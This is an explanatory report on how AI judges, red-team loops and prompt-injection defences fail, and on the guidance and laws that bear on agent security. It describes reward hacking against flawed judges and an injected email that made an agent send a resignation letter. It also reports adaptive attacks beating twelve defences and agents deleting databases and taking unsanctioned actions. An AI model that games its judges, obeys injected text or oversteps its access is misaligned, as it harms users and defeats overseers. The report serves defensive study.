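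A judge can also be very consistent and still biased. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its own verdicts but favoured the answer in one position about 69% of the time. A judge that does well on one benchmark may do poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which tests agreement with people's preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether the judge picks the correct answer.

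### Judges that favour related models

A Qwen judge might prefer answers from Qwen models because of bias or because those answers are better. To separate these explanations, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how different judges treated the same answers, with no model judging its own. In 9,312 comparisons among four model families, Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others. Each family's answers did better with that family's judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

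Familiarity is a likely cause of the preference for related models. On average, the judge assigned about twice as much probability to each token in an answer from a related model as to one from an unrelated model. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for this difference, the preference shrank by 61%, though this doesn't prove that familiarity causes it.

The average advantage of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in a top-ten list from the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, so the choice of judge could change the order of a close ranking. Awuni and colleagues tested models from 2024. The effect also varies between families. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

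### Credit for answers with no content

A model acting as a judge can accept a response with no substantive content, even when the judge is given the correct answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, a reference answer and one of ten such responses. On a set of questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B marked these responses as correct 66.2% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51.4% and GPT-4o 10.4%. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 did so less than 1% of the time, though o1's rate rose above 10% for one response on another dataset.

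The judges seem to have reacted to superficial features instead of comparing the response with the reference. Larger judges were often more vulnerable, and majority voting did not reliably help. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped substantially, perhaps because some judges solved the problem themselves and then approved their own solution.

Zhao and colleagues discovered the flaw when a training run collapsed. The model had learned to write empty responses of fewer than 30 tokens, and the judge kept rewarding them. The team then added 20,000 responses with no real content, labelled as wrong, to the 160,000 examples used to train a judge. Judges trained on the combined data accepted almost none of the empty responses in most tests, and still agreed well with people on ordinary answers. The fix may not cover other kinds of empty response.

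### Training against a flawed judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of an answer's true quality, the judge's bias and random noise. Training raises this score, and the easiest way for the trained model to raise it may be reward hacking, which means writing answers that the judge overrates.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured reward hacking by training the same small model with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the results but was not used in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and counted how many all three panel members rejected.

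| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

A judge that grades most criteria correctly can therefore still be wrong about most of the improvements it rewards. The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size: giving full credit for meeting only part of a criterion, crediting things the answer never stated, and accepting a related point in place of the required one. Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

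The damage also appeared on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The model trained with the weak judge improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training score kept rising, so monitoring it would not have revealed the decline.

The rubrics were incomplete, so a better judge did not solve the problem. The panel compared medical answers the model gave before and after it was trained with the strong judge. It chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but the original model's answer on 78.4% when it did not. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, and less than 9% to errors or content it should avoid. The trained model wrote longer answers with more facts, including more false ones.

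The panel may have disfavored the trained answers partly because of a bias against length, which Lukassen and colleagues also found in 2026 judges. But it also rated them as less accurate, and length alone would not explain the rise in false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the exact percentages could differ in another run.

Developers can detect this kind of reward hacking by having a second judge grade a sample of answers during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps with a stronger judge from another model family. If the first judge's scores rise while the second's fall, the model has probably learned to exploit the first judge. A constant difference between the judges, such as the first scoring every answer 0.1 higher, would not make their scores move in opposite directions.

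Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. When training was working, this probability rose. With the weak judge, it stopped rising at roughly the point where the panel's scores peaked.

### Checking the judge

People should grade a random sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the judge provides rewards, the sample needs to include recent answers from the model in training, since its answers change as it learns what the judge rewards. A sample of 400 answers can measure overall agreement, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points if the judge agrees with people on 85% of them, but it may miss a rare fault. Human grades are also imperfect. Awuni and colleagues excluded one of their three annotators,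 and the remaining two agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons.

Asking a judge model to compare each pair of answers in both orders cancels a simple preference for one position. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the judge chose the same answer both times, and otherwise recorded a tie. This doubles the number of judgments and can discard useful information. In Awuni and colleagues' study, 55.4% of pairs got opposite verdicts when the order changed, and so became ties. *Judging the Judges* found that swapping lowered three models' accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 points on deliberately misleading comparisons, possibly because a correct verdict in one order became a tie when the judge failed in the other.

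Using judges from several model families reduces the advantage any one family gets, but shared errors limit the benefit, as in other votes among models. Lukassen and colleagues found that the same prompts tended to mislead both language model judges and typed decision models.

A judge's stated confidence can help decide which verdicts a person should review. In most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, the typed decision models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those given with more than 90%. Adding an emotional tone or a fake citation to the better answer changed even confident verdicts, so reviewing only low-confidence verdicts would miss some of the worst errors.

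Ordinary software should check whatever it can, so that the judge model has to assess only what remains. Software can run a program's tests, compare a final number with the correct one, reject an empty answer, or confirm that a cited document exists, and the answer's style does not affect any of these checks. When the judge has to do the checking itself, a reference answer helps. In Zheng and colleagues' small test on maths problems, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 cases without a reference answer and 3 of 20 with one.

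### Automated red teaming

In automated red teaming, an attacker model does the work of a human red team. It proposes an attack, the target model responds, and a scorer rates how close the attack came to its goal. The attacker uses the score to improve its next attempt. Once the attacker has found attacks that work, the developer trains the target to resist them and repeats the process.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a loop for the agent in its Atlas browser, which can click and type on websites for a user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections. This attacker could test an attack in a simulator before settling on it. The simulator returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, not just whether the attack had worked. Outside attackers can't see the agent's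 full reasoning, so OpenAI expected its own attacker to find weaknesses first.

In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's boss a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI says the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports, including some that led the agent through dozens or hundreds of steps.

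OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It also used the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model. The post gives no success rates before and after the update, so it doesn't show how much safer the agent became. OpenAI writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

By July 2026 OpenAI had a successor, GPT-Red, which it trained alongside a varied set of defending models, according to The Hacker News (2026). Training against several defenders should stop the attacker from relying on one model's peculiarities. OpenAI used GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported that Sol failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct prompt injections. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of test scenarios,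 compared with 13% for human red teamers.

The scorer in this loop has the same weaknesses as any other judge. If it counts harmless responses as successful attacks, the attacker learns to elicit more of them, and the developer trains the target to fix problems that don't exist. If it misses successful attacks, the attacker stops exploring the weaknesses they exploit. Deterministic checks work well for many attacks on agents, because software can confirm whether the agent sent an email or moved money.

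### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

Many published defences did well against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of these defences with adaptive attacks, which they adjusted to each defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power and, in some tests, could see details such as a filter's confidence score. They generally followed the original evaluations and checked successful attacks by hand, because automated scorers can be fooled.

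| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% against all three |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% against three, 71% against PIGuard |
| Checks using hidden information | Data Sentinel, MELON | Bypassed Data Sentinel in every case, 76% to 95% against MELON |

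AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The adaptive attacks raised all three rates to at least 95%. The benchmarks and goals varied, so the table doesn't show which defence is best.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest in which more than 500 people, who had less information about the systems, produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting. This weakens the objection that few real attackers have so much computing power or information. On a subset of the tests, the people collectively broke every scenario, while an automated search broke 69%. OpenAI found the reverse when it compared GPT-Red with its human testers. The results may differ because so many people took part in the contest and only one had to succeed in each scenario. GPT-Red is also a newer attacker.

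All 12 defences are designed either to make a model resist attacks or to detect them. Unlike CaMeL, none of them limits what an agent can do once it has been fooled, so the study is not evidence against that approach. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in filters because they are easy to add and they block unsophisticated attacks.

The study also helps explain why OpenAI keeps its attacker running. Earlier work on image classifiers found that training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection against new ones, while searching for new attacks during training gave meaningful protection against the kinds the search covered. OpenAI's loop also searches for new attacks during training, but the target may still be vulnerable to attacks that the attacker never learns to find.

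### Why the number of attempts matters

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, because an attacker needs only one success. The relevant figure is pass@k, which here means the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

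| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Reducing the success rate of attack messages from 1% to 0.1% is useful, but an attacker who can send ten times as many has about the same chance of success as before, so limits on how often one person can try and alerts after repeated failures are also part of the defence.

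Repeated attacks on a model are not independent of each other. According to VentureBeat, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6, in a system that operates a computer through its screen and had no extra safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. If further attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 86% after ten attempts. It was 78.6% after 200, so the model probably resisted some attacks no matter how often the tester tried.

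With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a coding environment, it was 0% even without safeguards. A developer could truthfully report 0%, 17.8%, 57.1% or 78.6% for the same model, depending on the setting, the safeguards and the number of attempts.

### What passing a test proves

Nasr and colleagues write that a test can fail to break a defence but cannot prove that it is robust. A pass shows that particular attackers, with certain information and a certain number of attempts, did not break one version of the system. Even 200 independent failed attacks in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.5% per attempt. Adding a tool or changing the model can also open a route of attack that the test did not cover.

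A pass is stronger evidence of security if the attackers knew how the defence worked, adapted to it, and had a large budget. In a test of leading models by AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts per model. Nearly all the confirmed successes came from attacks that another model revised after each refusal, and these usually succeeded within one or two revisions. Fixed attacks are still useful for checking that an update hasn't brought back an old weakness.

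Resistance to outside attackers is also weak evidence of what an agent will do on its own. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The following month, the same model took most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's cyber tests.

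## What published guidance and law now require

By late 2026, an industry group, a community of security specialists, several national cyber agencies and a few legislatures had published guidance and rules relevant to deciding whether an agent's test results are good enough to release it. Most are voluntary. The binding rules cover only a list of sensitive uses or a small number of very large developers, so they probably would not have applied to EchoLeak, the fake Postmark package or the database deletions at Replit and PocketOS.

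### Five groups and their duties

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on the safety of advanced models. The Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 3, 2026) divides responsibility for agent security among five groups.

Model developers can anticipate how people will use their models, and they still have work to do on prompt injection, poisoned memory and safe tool use. Deployers, who offer the agent to users, can run it in a sandbox, give it only the permissions it needs, watch for unusual behaviour and keep logs where appropriate. Users choose what to entrust to the agent, and the possible damage grows with the permissions they grant.

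The brief gives the other two groups much less to do. It describes tool and harness providers only as suppliers of parts that others build into their agents, and assigns them no specific task. According to the brief, third parties, such as merchants and sites hosting the services an agent visits, "may be able to detect" how much authority the agent has.

That leaves a gap in cases like PocketOS. Anthropic made the model, Cursor supplied the agent, PocketOS used it and Railway hosted the data. Under the brief, least privilege was the responsibility of Cursor as the deployer, or of PocketOS as the user granting permissions. Only Railway could add a delay before its API permanently deleted data, but the brief doesn't require hosting companies to do so.

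The Frontier Model Forum's technical advice is better. It warns against relying on detection alone and favours limits on tools and actions that no text in the context window can override. For riskier uses, it suggests that an agent never have all three parts of the lethal trifecta at once. It also warns that approval requests may create only an illusion of oversight if users click through them. However, much of the brief describes what "some developers" already do, so it sets few standards that a company could fail to meet.

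### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its list of common flaws in web applications, published a similar list for agents in December 2025. More than 100 people contributed, and the review board included representatives of NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, according to OWASP (2025).

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten risks and matches most of them to public incidents. The first is an attacker taking over an agent's goal, which EchoLeak illustrates. The others are misuse of tools, abuse of identities and privileges, compromised suppliers, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents.

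The list is useful for asking what could go wrong, but its categories overlap, and the choice of category can affect the remedy. Sotiropoulos and colleagues put the Replit deletion under rogue agents, along with misalignment and concealment. It fits just as well under privileges, because the agent had direct access to the live database. A company that files the incident under rogue agents may look for a better-behaved model, even though separating the databases would have protected the records whatever the model did.

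The list was still in use in September 2026, when OWASP (2026) announced a new edition of its separate list for language model applications and linked the two. The new edition drew on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion. Its third-ranked entry is "excessive agency", which means giving an agent more access or freedom than is safe. OWASP also accepted the donation of an Agent Control Standard, meant to help software enforce limits on an agent's access and freedom while it runs. Neither list is binding, though a customer could write either into a contract.

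### Guidance from governments

On May 1, 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The guidance is much more detailed than the Forum's brief. It recommends an approved list of tools and versions, separate identities for agents, and credentials that expire when a job ends. It also recommends that the people designing or operating the system, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval. Deleting critical records is one of its examples of such an action, so following the guidance would have required a person's approval before the PocketOS agent could delete the database.

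The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. At the start of the same document, they note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so many organisations have evidently gone beyond this advice. The guidance is advisory, and in July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was still urging organisations to read it.

In the United States, NIST's AI centre, then called CAISI, began an agent-standards programme in February. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) promised voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, support for open protocols, and research on how agents prove their identity. The centre is now called CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, explains that the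 US government has adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". In December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its general AI risk framework for public comment.

The centre's most specific text on agents is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October after the summer's security tests had reached real companies. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. These organisations should tell agents the limits of the task, restrict network access to an approved list where possible, and assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. They should also notify the government of incidents.

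The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits. The inclusion of implicit limits matters for the AISI test, whose prompt had not stated what the agents could do on the internet. The definition would also cover a serious database deletion. However, it treats an action caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as instructed, because an adversary gave the instruction, so EchoLeak would be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. An investigator may need days to establish whether an agent acted on its own or followed hidden text, and could hardly choose between the control and cybersecurity incident procedures before then.

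### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets binding rules on reliability and security, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, marking exams, scoring credit, policing or running critical infrastructure. Others are part of a product, such as a medical device or a lift, that already needs outside safety approval. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered, but one that writes software or answers office email would not.

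The article requires such a system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. Its provider must state the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use. The article doesn't set a minimum level of accuracy or specify which metrics to use. A provider could report that a hiring agent is right 80% of the time without saying how often it makes the same decision when it assesses the same applicant again. The duty to perform consistently suggests that somebody should check this, but the article doesn't require repeated runs.

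Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interacting with people or other systems. That wording is broad enough to include a tool that returns a plausible but wrong number. Accepted remedies include backups and fail-safe plans.

The rule on feedback loops applies only to systems that keep learning after release. It requires the provider to remove or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. A clear example is a hiring system that retrains itself on the careers of people it selected. Training a new model on an old model's output before release, as Shumailov and colleagues did nine times, doesn't clearly fall under the rule. Article 10 of the Act is closer to covering that case, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to manage the quality and origin of their training data.

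Article 15 requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning attacks on training data or pre-trained components. A provider that adapts someone else's model is unlikely to find 250 poisoned documents in the original training data, so in practice it would have to rely on the supplier's records and its own tests. The poisoning clause covers only attacks, so if a teacher model passes on a hidden trait that nobody planted, the relevant rules are the general duties on robustness and data quality.

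These requirements do not apply yet. They were originally due to take effect on August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and August 2, 2027 for regulated products. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed on amendments that postpone the dates to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products.

### Which incidents developers must report

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, so the two should cover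 broadly the same events.

California's definition covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

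A catastrophic risk here means one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

Only the last kind of event requires no actual harm. For example, a developer might have to report that a model in use inside a laboratory secretly disabled the software monitoring it. But the law excludes deception during a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

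The July 2026 intrusions would probably not qualify. Agents broke into real companies, but there were no reported injuries and the known damage was far below the threshold. The law covers only deception of the developer, and the deception in the AISI test was aimed mostly at strangers, such as the open-source project's maintainer. Anthropic and OpenAI published their accounts anyway, which is some evidence that voluntary disclosure can work, but a less open company could have kept quiet.

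Everyday failures are even further from the definition. PocketOS lost its bookings, but nobody was physically hurt, and the developer of postmark-mcp was not a frontier developer. Even an injury wouldn't always be enough. If an agent read a wrong number from a hospital database and recommended a dangerous dose, a lawyer could reasonably argue that the model had made a mistake, not that anyone had lost control of it. Other laws may still apply. A real theft of personal data by EchoLeak's method could trigger data-breach rules, which don't depend on whether AI was involved.

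### What the texts require for each addition

The table gives one of the more concrete requirements for each addition.

| Addition | Requirement | Source | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Allow only approved tools and versions, and keep checking that they are secure | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | No |
| Code execution | Limit network access, to an approved list where possible, and route it through a monitored gateway | NIST, NSA and CISA | No |
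| Synthetic data | Guard against poisoned training data and, in systems that keep learning, harmful feedback loops | EU AI Act, Article 15 | For high-risk systems, from December 2027 |
| Teams of models | Authenticate every call between agents and log their exchanges together | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | No |
| Model judges | Do not rely only on AI systems to monitor agents | NIST, NSA and CISA | No |

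Synthetic data gets the least attention. Article 15 doesn't mention it by name. The six agencies recommend generating it for use as adversarial training examples, but they don't ask developers to record which model generated each example or to test whether rare cases have disappeared. A developer could follow all of their advice on training and still pass a hidden trait from a teacher model to a student model.

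The agencies' advice on teams of agents is more specific, but it misses a known route of attack. Authentication proves which agent sent a message. It would not have caught the planted instruction in Peters-Gill and colleagues' job-applicant test, because the message carrying it came from the orchestrator. The agencies also suggest having redundant agents validate one another's output, but they don't advise measuring how often those agents make the same mistakes, which affects how useful the second check is.

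The guidance on model judges mostly concerns monitoring. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the October practices caution against leaving monitoring entirely to other AI systems. But Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress the same month that frontier companies relied almost entirely on AI to monitor their test agents, because people could not read so much data. The practices also include validating the monitors. None of these texts sets a similar check, such as comparing a sample of verdicts with human grades, for judges that rank models on a benchmark or supply rewards in training.

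### Whether general rules can be tested

Much of this guidance is too general for an auditor to show that a vendor has failed to follow it. Two competent auditors could both cite least privilege and still disagree about whether an email assistant needs access to a week of messages or a year of them. An auditor can test a more specific rule, such as one that the assistant's credentials must not be able to delete backups. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible", and the Frontier Model Forum notes that standard tests are lacking both for resistance to attack and for reliability without an attacker. Customers therefore learn very little about how two vendors compare from knowing that both follow the guidance.

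The usual reply is that detailed rules would soon be out of date. NIST, NSA and CISA expect new technical solutions to keep changing how developers carry out their practices, and recent history supports them. If a regulator in 2025 had approved any defence that held the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo to 2%, spotlighting could have passed and then failed against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks. A rule about how MCP servers must protect sessions would have become obsolete in July 2026, when the protocol dropped sessions.

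These are good reasons not to write a benchmark score or a protocol feature into law, but much weaker reasons to avoid rules about results. An auditor can check that an agent cannot reach a forbidden address, or that a person can restore what it deleted, whichever sandbox or database the company uses. A regulator could require anyone who publishes an attack success rate to state the number of attempts and whether the attackers adapted to the defence. Anyone who publishes a reliability figure could be required to state how many times they ran each task. Such rules would probably last for years, but they wouldn't establish whether a model will resist an attack that nobody has tried, which would remain a matter of judgement.

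The EU has kept the AI Act general and left the details to standards bodies, which can revise a standard without reopening the Act. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. But the standards were late, which was a main reason the EU postponed Article 15, by sixteen months for the listed uses and by a year for regulated products.
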